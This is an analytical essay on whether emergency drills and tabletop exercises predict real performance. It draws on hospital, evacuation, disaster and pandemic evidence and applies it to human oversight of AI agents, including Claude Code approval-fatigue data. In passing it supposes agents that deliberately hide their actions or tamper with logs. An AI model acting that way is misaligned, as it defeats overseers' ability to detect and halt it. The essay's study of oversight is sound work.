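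The closer parallel with AI oversight is that Rogers depended on other people's reading of the data, as an executive deciding whether to withdraw a model will usually depend on an engineer's summary. A tabletop exercise normally skips this step, because the facilitator supplies the correct interpretation along with the news. An equivalent exercise for the Vincennes would have begun with "a civilian airliner is climbing towards you", and nobody would have fired. Rehearsing can even lead people to the wrong interpretation. For example, a team that spent last week discussing rogue agents might mistake a routine bug for one.

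### When experts recognise what to do

The psychologist Gary Klein reached a more encouraging view of people under pressure. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions they had made at fires. The commanders rarely remembered comparing options. Usually they had recognised the kind of fire and thought of a workable action as they did so. They then imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they saw no problem. Otherwise, they adjusted the plan or moved on to the next one that occurred to them.

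This way of deciding puts little strain on working memory, so stress may harm it less than it harms careful deliberation. It also means a tabletop exercise could make experts look worse than they are. A commander who judges a fire by its sound, heat and smoke colour gets none of these cues on paper, and might argue about options for ten minutes in the exercise but act effectively within seconds at a real fire.

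Klein's evidence is limited because commanders who describe past decisions may forget options they considered, and quick decisions aren't always good ones. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for research on errors of judgement, tried to find where they disagreed about expert intuition and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that people can develop reliable intuitions only if their environment contains regular patterns and they get enough practice, with prompt, clear feedback, to learn them.

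Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well. A commander sees many fires, burning buildings tend to behave in similar ways, and a bad decision often shows within minutes. Overseeing AI agents meets them less well. The company may replace the model every few months, and the new one may fail in different ways. Serious control incidents are too rare for any one engineer to see many. Feedback is also poor. An engineer who halts an agent may never learn whether it was about to do harm, and one who approves a harmful action may not find out for weeks, if ever.

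On-call engineers build up expertise in ordinary outages, where they can see whether the service comes back, and some of it should carry over. They may recognise a runaway process at a glance and know which access to cut first. But they may also think they are seeing an ordinary outage when an agent is deliberately hiding what it does. Research described by the Flight Safety Foundation found something similar in pilots, whose responses to emergencies tended to follow patterns they had seen before.

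More varied experience may help operators handle surprises. In a small study reported by Werfelman (2023), airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed readings. Test pilots deal with odd aircraft behaviour as part of their job, though they may also have been quicker to begin with. Few AI overseers have an equivalent background, except perhaps those whose job is to try to make models misbehave.

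### Long before the alarm

People who supervise automated systems spend most of their time watching for problems that don't occur, and people are bad at this. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. Within about half an hour they began missing more of the double steps, even though they were trying to pay attention and had nothing else to do.

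People also come to trust reliable automation and look elsewhere. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that this over-trust appears mainly when people have other tasks to do at the same time. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. US accident investigators found that the operator had been looking at a mobile phone. The operator would surely have promised beforehand to brake for a pedestrian, and braking didn't require overcoming fear, embarrassment or a commercial incentive.

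A supervisor who does respond must first take back control. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume driving after a period of automation, with no emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, drivers took over faster in urgent situations and after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly when holding a device such as a phone. These times don't transfer to AI oversight, where a person may have to read pages of logs to understand what is happening. But the wide range suggests that an average would be a poor guide to how long a particular person will need.

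The most direct evidence now comes from people who use AI coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was originally set up to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe, so a careful person would also approve most of them.

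To find out whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

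This drop looks like habit, although people who click quickly may also get through more requests, so those who reached the later requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so developers might catch more. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care.

Anthropic compared the testers with an automated check that it was about to make the default. The check blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a comparison that favours its product, and other dangerous commands might give different results. Still, these figures are a bad sign for any company whose safety plan relies on a person to catch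 what the software misses.

Users approve plans less readily than individual commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, they reject it 39% of the time. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous, so the rates for plans and commands measure somewhat different things. But a plan is rarer and more interesting to read than one more command in a long series, and users evidently do read it.

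Many users have stopped reviewing commands: by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. The automated check leaves people even less to watch. In *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic quotes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed, though the engineer still reviews work that affects other teams. Parasuraman and Manzey found the most over-trust when people divided their attention in this way.

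If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The person then has to take over partway through a task they haven't been following, after the agent has repeatedly tried actions that the check flagged as unsafe. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Both arrangements may be sensible, but they depend on people paying closer attention than most of the testers did.

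A tabletop exercise can't reveal any of this, because everyone in the room is alert and waiting for something to go wrong. Engineers would almost certainly say no if asked whether they would let an agent delete a customer's database. But they would be considering a single command that the facilitator had picked out, which is more like reviewing a plan than approving the sixtieth request of the day. Anthropic didn't report asking its testers beforehand what they would do, so the difference between what they would have said and what they did is unknown. If even half of them had said they would refuse a clearly dangerous command, their answers would have overstated the actual refusal rate more than threefold.

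## Does performance in drills match performance in real emergencies?

Testing whether an exercise predicts a real response requires results from both. Studies of tabletop exercises have almost always had results only from the exercise. Hospitals and fire researchers have come closer to having both, because cardiac arrests are common in large hospitals and cameras can film people leaving a building. But they have mostly studied drills in which people carry out the response rather than discuss it, so their findings are only indirect evidence about tabletops.

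### What a tabletop score measures

In 2009, Elena Savoia and colleagues published a questionnaire that lets participants in public health tabletops score their own agencies. They tested 42 questions on 179 officials at three exercises in Massachusetts and Maine, and kept 37 of the questions. These cover leadership, communication, disease surveillance, disease control and mass-casualty care. Answers to questions on the same topic agreed well, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.81 out of a maximum of 1 for every topic.

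A high alpha means that participants who rate their agency's leadership highly on one question tend to do so on the next, but they could all be too optimistic. Savoia and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that the scores were related to an outside criterion, and it came from the exercises rather than later emergencies. *Inter-Agency Communication and Operations Capabilities during a Hospital Functional Exercise* (2012) describes a similar tool for functional exercises, with 22 questions, an alpha of at least 0.83 and equally preliminary evidence of validity. The article notes a substantial need for "prospectively validated tools", meaning tools whose scores researchers have checked against later events.

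Researchers disagree about whether participants overrate their own performance in exercises. *Evaluation of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) cites guidance warning that they do, two studies in which participants' scores agreed well with those of outside observers, and one in which participants judged themselves more harshly than the observers did. When 27 people answered the paper's own questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, their answers to two of its four parts were only partly consistent. Even if participants and observers agreed perfectly, their scores would measure performance in the exercise, not in a real emergency.

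Software can now record what players do, so researchers needn't rely on players' self-assessments. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský et al., 2026) studied 23 teams, most of them students, who played an organisation's security staff during a cyberattack. For about 90 minutes, each team received injects through a web browser, blocked suspicious addresses, investigated the attack and answered emails from invented colleagues. Teams succeeded by completing milestones, up to 18 in all.

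A statistical model could use the emails and logged actions to tell completed milestones from missed ones fairly well. Given one of each, it would pick the completed one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the actions and milestones came from the same exercise, so we can use the model to see which teams were doing well in the exercise, but not how they would handle a real attack.

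Differences between teams accounted for about a fifth of the variation in success, which suggests that some teams were consistently better than others. Part of this may reflect the exercise, because the Czech and Estonian teams played different ones. Drills can predict which teams will do better in real attacks only if the differences between teams last. Testing such a prediction would require following the teams into jobs where they faced real attacks, which Borchers and colleagues didn't attempt.

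### Counting the studies that used real events

Reviews of research on exercises show that researchers rarely check results against a later emergency. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed exercises in health care. *Collaboration Exercises in Emergency Work*, by Carlström, Berlin and colleagues, covers full-scale exercises involving several emergency services. Chambers and colleagues looked for lessons about designing public health exercises.

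| Review | Studies | What the studies mostly measured | Studies that measured a real response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skryabina and colleagues, 2017 | 86 | Participants' knowledge and confidence, gaps in plans | Only a few |
| Carlström and colleagues, 2019 | 7 | Participants' ratings of the exercise | None |
| Chambers and colleagues, 2025 | 15 | Participants' feedback and organisers' reflections | None |

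The zeros are partly due to the reviews' selection criteria. Carlström and colleagues included only studies based on questionnaires, and Chambers and colleagues left out studies with no lessons for exercise design. Still, none of the three reviews found a substantial body of research on real responses.

The 477 participants in the studies that Carlström and colleagues pooled rated the exercises' usefulness in real work at 3.64 out of 5 on average. These ratings are predictions by people who had just spent a day on the exercise. Each study had at least one of the reviewers among its authors. A small group of researchers therefore designed the questionnaire, ran the studies and reviewed the results, though this doesn't make the ratings wrong.

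*Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises* reviewed 20 studies to determine how effective simulation is "as assessed in full-scale exercises", so the test of effectiveness was again an exercise, not a real emergency. *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* (Beerens and Tehler, 2016), a broader review of how organisers evaluate disaster exercises, found that the field had lacked even a comprehensive overview.

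It can be hard to show progress from one exercise to the next, let alone from an exercise to an emergency. Verheul, Dückers and colleagues compared the first and last evaluation reports that Dutch hospitals submitted after mass-casualty exercises. The number of problems rose in six categories, fell in six and stayed the same in two. They couldn't establish that the participants had learned anything. The hospitals may have improved while the evaluators became stricter, but we can't tell from the reports.

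### Two exercises before a bombing

One study followed exercise participants into a real emergency. On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. Two months earlier, health services in the area had rehearsed similar attacks twice within eight days. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders, with about 400 imaginary casualties. In Exercise Socrates, staff responded in real time to a simulated bombing and shooting at Manchester airport and distributed 187 casualties among hospitals under a new plan.

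Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health staff, 79 of them in Manchester, who had responded to attacks. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who hadn't. But the two groups rated their own performance almost the same on average (4.06 and 3.94), and the difference could easily be chance.

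When asked directly, 24 of the 28 Socrates participants said the exercise had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 Elsa participants. This may mean people get more from acting out a response than from talking one through, but the numbers are small, eight people attended both exercises, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, whose jobs on the night were different.

In interviews, some staff gave convincing details. One said that because of Exercise Socrates, they had kept operating theatre space free for head injuries, which they believed saved lives. Another said they panicked for a couple of minutes, then found the card listing their tasks and "worked like clockwork". Staff also said managers decided to use the new plan, which was still being developed, because the exercise had given them confidence in it.

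If so, the exercise helped everyone who worked under the plan, including people who had never heard of Socrates, and comparing participants with non-participants would miss much of the benefit. The study describes its evidence as "strong" and "objective", but the evidence consists of what people remembered and felt three to seven months later. Nobody recorded how quickly or how well each person worked, either in the exercises or on the night of the bombing. The study is therefore some evidence that the training helped, but it can't show whether people who did well in Socrates also did well after the bombing.

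### Mock and real cardiac arrests

Cardiac arrest is a much better test case. Large hospitals have hundreds of arrests a year, staff follow a standard procedure, and each minute of delay matters. Hospitals also rehearse arrests on the wards, using a mannequin as the patient and whichever staff are on duty. Researchers can time the same steps, such as giving the first electric shock, in both drills and real arrests.

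In *Inhospital cardiac arrest*, a study of 36 unannounced drills, staff typically took 37 seconds to recognise the arrest and another 37 to begin chest compressions. They took 144 seconds to call the cardiac arrest team and 221 to give the first shock. In real arrests at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, the median time to the first shock was 3 minutes, slightly shorter than in the drills (Ruangsomboon, Surabenjawongse and colleagues, 2023, *Association between cardiopulmonary resuscitation audit results*).

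American figures show a larger gap between drills and real emergencies, in the same direction. In *Hospitals with More-active Participation in Conducting Standardized In-situ Mock Codes*, Josey, Smith and colleagues (2018) report on 572 drills at 26 hospitals in the western United States. Staff gave a shock within two minutes in 35% of drills at the hospitals that drilled most for their size, and in 26% at the others. Paul Chan and colleagues (2008) analysed 6,789 real cardiac arrests at 369 American hospitals and found that about 70% of patients received a shock within two minutes.

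Hospital staff appear to be faster in real emergencies than in drills, the opposite of the pattern in the invented table of five teams. This is probably due to how arrests are noticed and timed, rather than to better performance. About 61% of the patients in the Siriraj study were already on a heart monitor when their hearts stopped, so staff knew at once. Staff also write down the times of a real arrest by hand, often afterwards and to the nearest minute, while in a drill a mannequin or an instructor's tablet records them to the second. These figures therefore don't support a level prediction, or even show whether a hospital should adjust its drill times up or down.

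An AI company could run into the same problem. It can't compare response times if it measures drills from when the facilitator speaks, but measures incidents from when an engineer later recalls having seen the alert. Software logs that the agent can't alter could solve much of this, since they record when an alert fired and when someone revoked a credential.

### Ranking hospital wards

Ruangsomboon and colleagues come closest to testing a rank prediction. Every two years, Siriraj Hospital audits each of its units with a simulated arrest. Staff know roughly when to expect the audit, but not the day or the scenario. At least three trained auditors watch for eight minutes and give a score out of 10, based on the first response, the treatment, the teamwork and how well staff activate the emergency system.

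The researchers compared the 2015 scores with 483 real arrests in 61 units. Each extra point on the audit went with 32% higher odds that a patient's heart would restart and keep beating for at least 20 minutes. If a patient's chance was 65% in one unit, it would be about 71% in a unit that scored a point higher. The time to the first shock was also about a third shorter with each extra point, though this estimate was based on only 55 arrests. Higher scores were also linked to better survival until discharge, but that link could have been due to chance.

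This is some of the best evidence that a drill score contains information about real performance. But the arrests happened in the two years before the audit, so the results don't show that the audit predicts later performance. The researchers reasonably chose this period because they were treating the audit as a test of how well units already performed, not as training. Units that see many arrests may do well in both drills and real arrests because they get more practice. The link was also mainly in intensive care, and the staff in a drill may not have been the ones who treated the real patients.

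Differences between units also accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in whether a patient's heart restarted, before the researchers took the scores into account. A manager could use the audit to decide which units need attention, but it would help little in predicting what happens to a particular patient.

The scores were a poor guide to changes in the hospital's overall performance.

| Audit year | Average score out of 10 | Units that passed |
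|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 7.3 | 86% |
| 2015 | 6.6 | 71% |
| 2017 | 6.3 | 64% |
| 2019 | 5.8 | 50% |

The share of patients whose hearts restarted didn't change over the years, and survival to discharge improved, although these scores would have predicted more deaths. The hospital had added new units with little experience of arrests, which may have lowered the average score. Ruangsomboon and colleagues also suspect that the scoring was inconsistent between audits. So a score can be useful for comparing units in the same year but misleading across years. A regulator who compares an AI company's 2026 exercise with its 2028 one could make the same mistake if the scenario and judges have changed.

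### Hospitals that drill more

Josey and colleagues compared 26 hospitals by how often they drilled. They grouped the hospitals by size and called a hospital "more active" if it ran more drills per bed than the typical hospital in its group. The more active hospitals ran a median of 17.6 drills a year per 100 beds, and the others ran 3.2. Among the 3,289 patients whose hearts stopped in 2017, 42.8% of those at more active hospitals survived to leave the hospital, compared with 31.8% of those at the others.

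A difference of 11 percentage points is large, and it hardly changed after the researchers adjusted for how ill each hospital's patients were. But it is less certain than the published margin of error suggests, because that margin was calculated as if the patients were independent, when they were grouped in only 26 hospitals, each with its own staff and habits. The difference also varied widely with hospital size. It was about 6 points in large hospitals and 24 in medium-sized ones, while in the smallest hospitals the less active group did slightly better, though this could be chance. In the more active medium-sized hospitals, 63.7% of patients survived, when the usual figure is 20 to 30%. Differences in their patients or record-keeping seem a more likely explanation than extraordinary care.

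The study compared survival with the number of drills a hospital ran, not with drill scores, so it doesn't test whether good performance in drills predicts good care. In the drills, staff at hospitals that ran more of them gave shocks sooner but were no better at chest compressions or teamwork. If drilling saved the extra lives, it's unclear how, especially since nobody measured how quickly staff gave shocks in the real arrests.

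Other hospitals have compared the years before and after they introduced drills. In *Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes After Implementation of Moderate Fidelity In Situ Simulation*, a children's heart unit recorded the time to the first dose of adrenaline in both drills and real arrests, and it fell in both. Predicting real times from drill times requires records of both, but the fact that both fell doesn't mean they were the same. *The Impact of Mock Code Simulation on the Resuscitation Practice and Patient Outcome* also found that staff began resuscitation sooner after drills started, but it had only 13 children before and 19 after. In two earlier studies that Josey and colleagues cite, children's survival rose from 33% to 53% and from 40% to 61%. These studies support a training benefit, but care may have improved over the same years for other reasons.

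Resuscitation is probably a favourable case for drills. A mannequin in cardiac arrest presents much the same problem as a real patient, and the right response has changed little for years. Staff also have nothing to gain by waiting, since the patient will die without help. An engineer facing a misbehaving agent often has none of these advantages. If drill scores are only modestly related to real results on a hospital ward, we should expect them to be less related in AI oversight, and less still when the exercise is only a discussion.

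### Leaving a building

Evacuation is closer to AI oversight in one respect, because people first have to decide whether the alarm is real. Fire researchers distinguish the time before people start to leave from the time they spend walking out. Before leaving, people look for information, ask colleagues what is happening, finish what they are doing and collect their things. An engineer who sees a strange alert may do much the same.

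Guylène Proulx and colleagues filmed office drills for Canada's National Research Council in the 1990s and found that workers took about a minute on average to start leaving. After a bomb exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993, Proulx and Rita Fahy asked survivors how long they had waited before starting to leave. The average was about 11 minutes in the tower nearer the explosion and more than 25 in the other, ten or more times as long as in the office drills.

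But the events differed as well as the people. The explosion knocked out the building's emergency communications, so many people got no alarm or instructions. In apartment building drills, Proulx found that residents took about three minutes to start leaving where they could hear the alarm well, and about nine where they couldn't. Survivors also reported the 1993 delays from memory, while cameras timed the drills.

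When terrorists attacked the same towers on 11 September 2001, people started to leave much sooner. In NIST's telephone interviews with 803 survivors, half of those from the lower floors of the north tower said they had started within about three minutes. The towers' managers had improved the alarms and drills after 1993, and two-thirds of the survivors had taken part in a fire drill in the year before the attack. Training may have helped, but the 2001 attack was also far more obviously dangerous, and many survivors remembered the 1993 bombing.

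Drills in the towers also typically ended with people gathered in a corridor to hear instructions, so slightly over half of the survivors had never used a stairwell there before that day. A tabletop exercise similarly stops when participants say they would cut off the AI's access, before anyone has tried to do it.

Evacuation drills, then, seem to underestimate how long people take to start moving in a real fire, though nobody can say by how much in general. Ruggiero Lovreglio and colleagues collected the available data on these delays in 2019 and found 103 drills but only 9 real fires. Nobody seems to have ranked buildings by their drill times and then checked the ranking against fires in the same buildings, which would require data from many more fires.

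### Why good tests are so rare

The shortage of real events limits almost all of this research. Even at Siriraj, a very large hospital, the comparison of failing units before and after an audit included only 16 arrests in five units. The researchers found no improvement, but with so few patients they could easily have missed one.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose drill scores and real containment times had a correlation of 0.5, which would be excellent for this kind of test. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 29 teams, each with a drill score and a real incident. For a correlation of 0.3, they would need about 85. The incidents would also have to be similar enough to compare, and each team would have to keep mostly the same members between its drill and its incident. Few companies have that many teams, so several would have to pool their records,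 including embarrassing ones.

Comparison groups are just as hard to find. Researchers can't stage the same bombing in a city that hasn't held an exercise, and no hospital would want to withhold training from half of its wards for years. Josey and colleagues call for a randomised trial, which is more feasible than it sounds because a hospital group could introduce drills on different wards at different times. AI companies could do the same with their on-call teams, though they would probably have to measure performance in unannounced drills instead of real incidents.

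Without random assignment, good management can make drills look more effective than they are. Imagine 20 hospitals where drills have no effect. In the ten well-run hospitals, 45% of cardiac arrest patients survive, compared with 30% in the ten badly run ones. Eight of the well-run hospitals drill often, but only two of the badly run ones do. Survival would average 42% in hospitals that drill often and 33% in the rest. That 9-point difference, due entirely to management, is nearly as large as the one Josey and colleagues found.

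Josey and colleagues acknowledge that their more active hospitals may also have done more to improve care in other ways. They note that overall death rates were about the same in both groups, whereas good management should have helped other patients too. This is a fair argument, but a hospital can have an excellent resuscitation committee that both runs the drills and buys better defibrillators, without being better at anything else.

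This kind of confounding is less of a problem for forecasting than for training. A regulator who only wants to know which AI companies will respond well could treat frequent drills as a sign of good management, even if the drills achieve nothing. But the sign would probably stop being reliable once companies knew about it, because badly run companies can hold drills too, and would hold more if regulators rewarded them for it.

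Reports on exercises also tend to come from people with an interest in the result. Dausey and colleagues helped to design the public health tabletops that they ran and evaluated, and the facilitators wrote the after-action reports. Several of the researchers who studied the Manchester exercises worked for Public Health England, the government agency that had helped to run them. Organisers know the plan and the players better than outsiders do, and both groups reported unflattering findings. But a facilitator who hopes to be invited back has little reason to report that a senior leader was indecisive.

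Exercises also vary in size and style. The tabletops that Dausey and colleagues reviewed had between 5 and 44 participants. Some facilitators did little more than read out the injects, while others asked questions throughout. A team that gets a helpful question every few minutes will look better prepared than an equally good team left to itself. AI exercises vary at least as much, so scores from two companies would be hard to compare even if both published them.

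## What happened when governments met crises they had rehearsed?

Large hospitals treat enough cardiac arrests for researchers to compare drills with real emergencies statistically. Governments rehearse disasters that may come once in a generation, so most of the evidence pairs one exercise with one event, which is too little to calculate a correlation. But official investigators can trace a particular promise from the exercise where people made it to the time they had to keep it, which the hospital studies couldn't do.

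### Six hundred buses

In July 2004, more than 300 officials met for eight days in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, a slow-moving hurricane pushed water over the levees and flooded New Orleans. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, lists the scenario's predicted effects, including 67,000 deaths, at least 200,000 people in need of evacuation after the storm, and hospital generators running out of fuel with patients still inside.

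Thirteen months later, Katrina flooded the city, and officials could see it was the event they had rehearsed. Two days before landfall, FEMA warned in briefing slides that Katrina's impact would exceed the exercise's projections.

The Pam scenario predicted the kinds of problem much better than their size. In testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (*Preparing for a Catastrophe*, 2006), Jesse St. Amant, the emergency director of a Louisiana parish, put Katrina's deaths at under 1,200, less than a fiftieth of the predicted number. He called Pam a success because local officials had learned from it how to improve evacuation. The state revised its plan for reversing traffic lanes, and over 1.2 million people left in the two days before landfall. But the scenario also had more than a million people leaving, so the evacuation can't explain much of the difference.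 Katrina's path, about 15 miles east of the city, probably explains more.

The clearest broken promise was about buses. Officials had known for years that about 100,000 residents had no way to leave on their own. At a follow-up workshop a month before Katrina, participants drew up a timeline for getting buses and drivers ready. *Post-Landfall Evacuation*, another chapter of the Senate report, describes what happened next.

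| Date in 2005 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late July | Participants call for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers, in place 50 hours before landfall |
| 26–29 August | A FEMA official asks the Department of Transportation to look for 1,000 to 2,000 buses, but nobody orders any |
| Monday 29 August | Katrina strikes. Louisiana's governor asks FEMA's director for 500 buses, and the director agrees |
| Wednesday 31 August, 1:45 a.m. | FEMA asks the Department of Transportation for 455 buses, 36 hours after the director agreed |
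| Wednesday, about 6:30 a.m. | The first buses reach a staging area outside the city |
| Thursday 1 September | Buses arrive in large numbers near the Superdome, the stadium where 20,000 to 30,000 people are waiting |

Once FEMA placed the order, the first buses took about five hours. The director couldn't explain the 36 hours before that.

The trouble arose partly because people left the workshop with different ideas of what they had agreed. The head of Louisiana's National Guard, who heard about it in a briefing, testified that FEMA had accepted responsibility for the evacuation. A FEMA official who attended remembered offering buses if the state or city asked for them. These could both have been honest accounts of the same conversation. The governor didn't request buses before landfall, and FEMA didn't offer any. The state's transportation secretary had signed an agreement in April accepting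 responsibility for evacuation transport, but thought the department was unsuited to the task and apparently told nobody outside the department. The transit agency never told city officials that as many as 200 city buses were on high ground throughout the flood.

There was a similar problem with supplies. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *A Failure of Initiative*, some state and parish officials regarded Pam as a "contract". One parish director expected FEMA's trucks of water, food and ice after 48 to 72 hours, and said substantial help took 11 days. Madhu Beriwal, whose company ran the exercise, called the resulting plan a "bridging document" that state and local officials were supposed to develop further. A FEMA official complained that the state had made progress on only one of its six main tasks.

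Other promises failed for lack of small sums of money. When the Hurricane Pam exercise ended, a Louisiana official said in FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) that planners would polish the action plans over the next 60 days. Senate investigators found that FEMA postponed a session that September because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel, although it eventually committed over $1.5 million to the project. By the following July, participants judged that transport planning was less than 10% done.

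Some of the rehearsed work went well. Rescuers took thousands of people to dry ground, roughly as planned, and doctors used triage centres that the workshops had designed. But without buses to take them further, many of the rescued people waited for days on motorway overpasses with little or no food and water. Responders could carry out the parts of the plan that needed only themselves and their equipment, whereas moving people onward depended on another agency having spent money beforehand.

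*A Failure of Initiative*, the House report on Hurricane Katrina, lists among its conclusions "a perplexing inability to learn from Hurricane Pam". That inability looks less perplexing given who would have had to pay for the buses, and when. Most of the failure happened during the thirteen fairly calm months between the Pam exercise and Katrina, so strong emotion explains little of it. An AI regulator and a company that agree in a tabletop exercise to "coordinate the shutdown" could easily fail in the same way. The risk is very different for an on-call engineer who can revoke an agent's access without relying on anyone else.

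### A pandemic, but the wrong one

The UK rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part from 13 government departments, the health services, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons, according to the UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017). Ministers attended mock meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee. East Devon Watch's *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (2020) describes the invented news network and the social media service, "Twister", that the organisers set up for the exercise.

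The official report, which the government has since published, found that command structures were sound but that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Among many other recommendations, it called for seven departments to review together how the country would manage a large number of excess deaths, and for further work on plans for prisons.

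COVID-19 arrived a little over three years later. In April 2020, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told reporters that "everything that was appropriate to do was done" in response to Cygnus, as BreakingNews.ie reported. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry disagreed. Its first report, *Module 1* (2024), has a section on what followed the exercises titled "A lack of action". The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* relays the finding that work on the recommendations was already two years behind schedule by 2019, and that preparations for a no-deal Brexit then delayed it further. According to Peters in The MJ, a magazine for council officials, the inquiry also heard that central government had kept the lessons secret from councils, which therefore had no chance to act on them.

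The event also differed from the one rehearsed. Critics have blamed the government for basing its early response on a blueprint for influenza, and Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the former chief medical officer Sally Davies regretted this. Even a government that had carried out every recommendation might have been slow to respond to a coronavirus. The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, called the response "too little, too late". It accepted that lockdown had become necessary, but thought this was because ministers had failed to act promptly (NEN's *COVID verdict*). That failure was in the timing of a decision nobody had planned to take, and Cygnus gave little warning of it.

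Cygnus's warning about capacity was right, but it was a fairly safe prediction, because few countries could have coped comfortably with a severe pandemic. It also came true partly because officials didn't fix the gaps. By 2019, the two-year delay was a better predictor of the UK's performance than anything participants had said in 2016.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* recommends that governments publish each exercise's findings within three months, followed by an action plan. Outsiders could then check whether governments were carrying out the plan.

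### The drill that became an emergency

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." There was no missile. The night supervisor at the state's emergency agency had decided to run a drill, but the day supervisor misunderstood the arrangements, so the drill went ahead without enough supervision. The drill message included the words "this is not a drill" (KPBS, 2018), and one officer believed it and sent the alert to the public.

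The agency told the governor within two minutes that the alert was false, but didn't post a correction on Twitter and Facebook until 8:20. The governor repeated it at 8:24 and blamed his delay on not knowing his Twitter password. The agency sent a correction through the alert system itself at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alarm.

In the terms used for AI incidents, detection took at most two minutes and containment more than half an hour. The agency had prepared to send a warning but not to retract one. The FCC, the US communications regulator, investigated and published its findings in *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. According to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the agency didn't require a second officer to confirm an alert before it went out. The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have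 prevented both the alert and the slow correction (NPSTC, *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*).

The rehearsal caused this emergency, so it doesn't test a forecast in the usual sense. But it shows how a person in an exercise acted when they sincerely believed the danger was real, which researchers rarely get to see. The officer sent the warning without hesitating over the embarrassment of a false alarm, as the agency would have wanted in a real attack. One officer is very little evidence, and an incoming missile leaves less room for doubt than an odd line in an AI agent's logs.

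Of these cases, Hawaii most resembles the work of an on-call engineer, who also sits at a screen, has minutes to act and may make a very public mistake. If a company can halt a payments agent in two minutes but needs a day to restart it, a false alarm takes the agent out of service for a day, and an engineer who knows this has a good reason to wait. A tabletop exercise that ends when somebody says "we'd cut it off" doesn't reach the restart. It is also unlikely to include a problem as mundane as a forgotten password.

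### Boston's hospitals

On 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring 264 others, 20 of them critically. Everyone who reached a hospital survived. James Hooley of the city's ambulance service said all the critical patients had left the scene within 20 minutes (CBS News' *Marathon Medical Response Strengthened After Bombing*).

Boston's hospitals had rehearsed a similar emergency before the Marathon bombing. In a 2011 exercise, they practised for a rush of patients after an explosion and a building collapse. A FEMA report quoted by HealthLeaders found that staff knew their roles because of earlier training and exercises. The Harvard Gazette's *Years of preparation helped Boston respond to Marathon tragedy* credits a decade of drills, along with the city's unusually large number of trauma centres. According to Erich's *The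 Boston Bombing Review* (2015), the official review praises medical responders for acting quickly and describes the system for treating many patients fast as well designed.

Richard Wolfe, the head of emergency medicine at one of the hospitals, put more weight on luck. WFDD reported that scores of emergency staff were already at the race and a medical tent stood yards from the explosions. Six top-level trauma centres were within a mile or two, and they were changing shifts, so twice the usual staff were available. Even so, hospitals made mistakes and had near misses.

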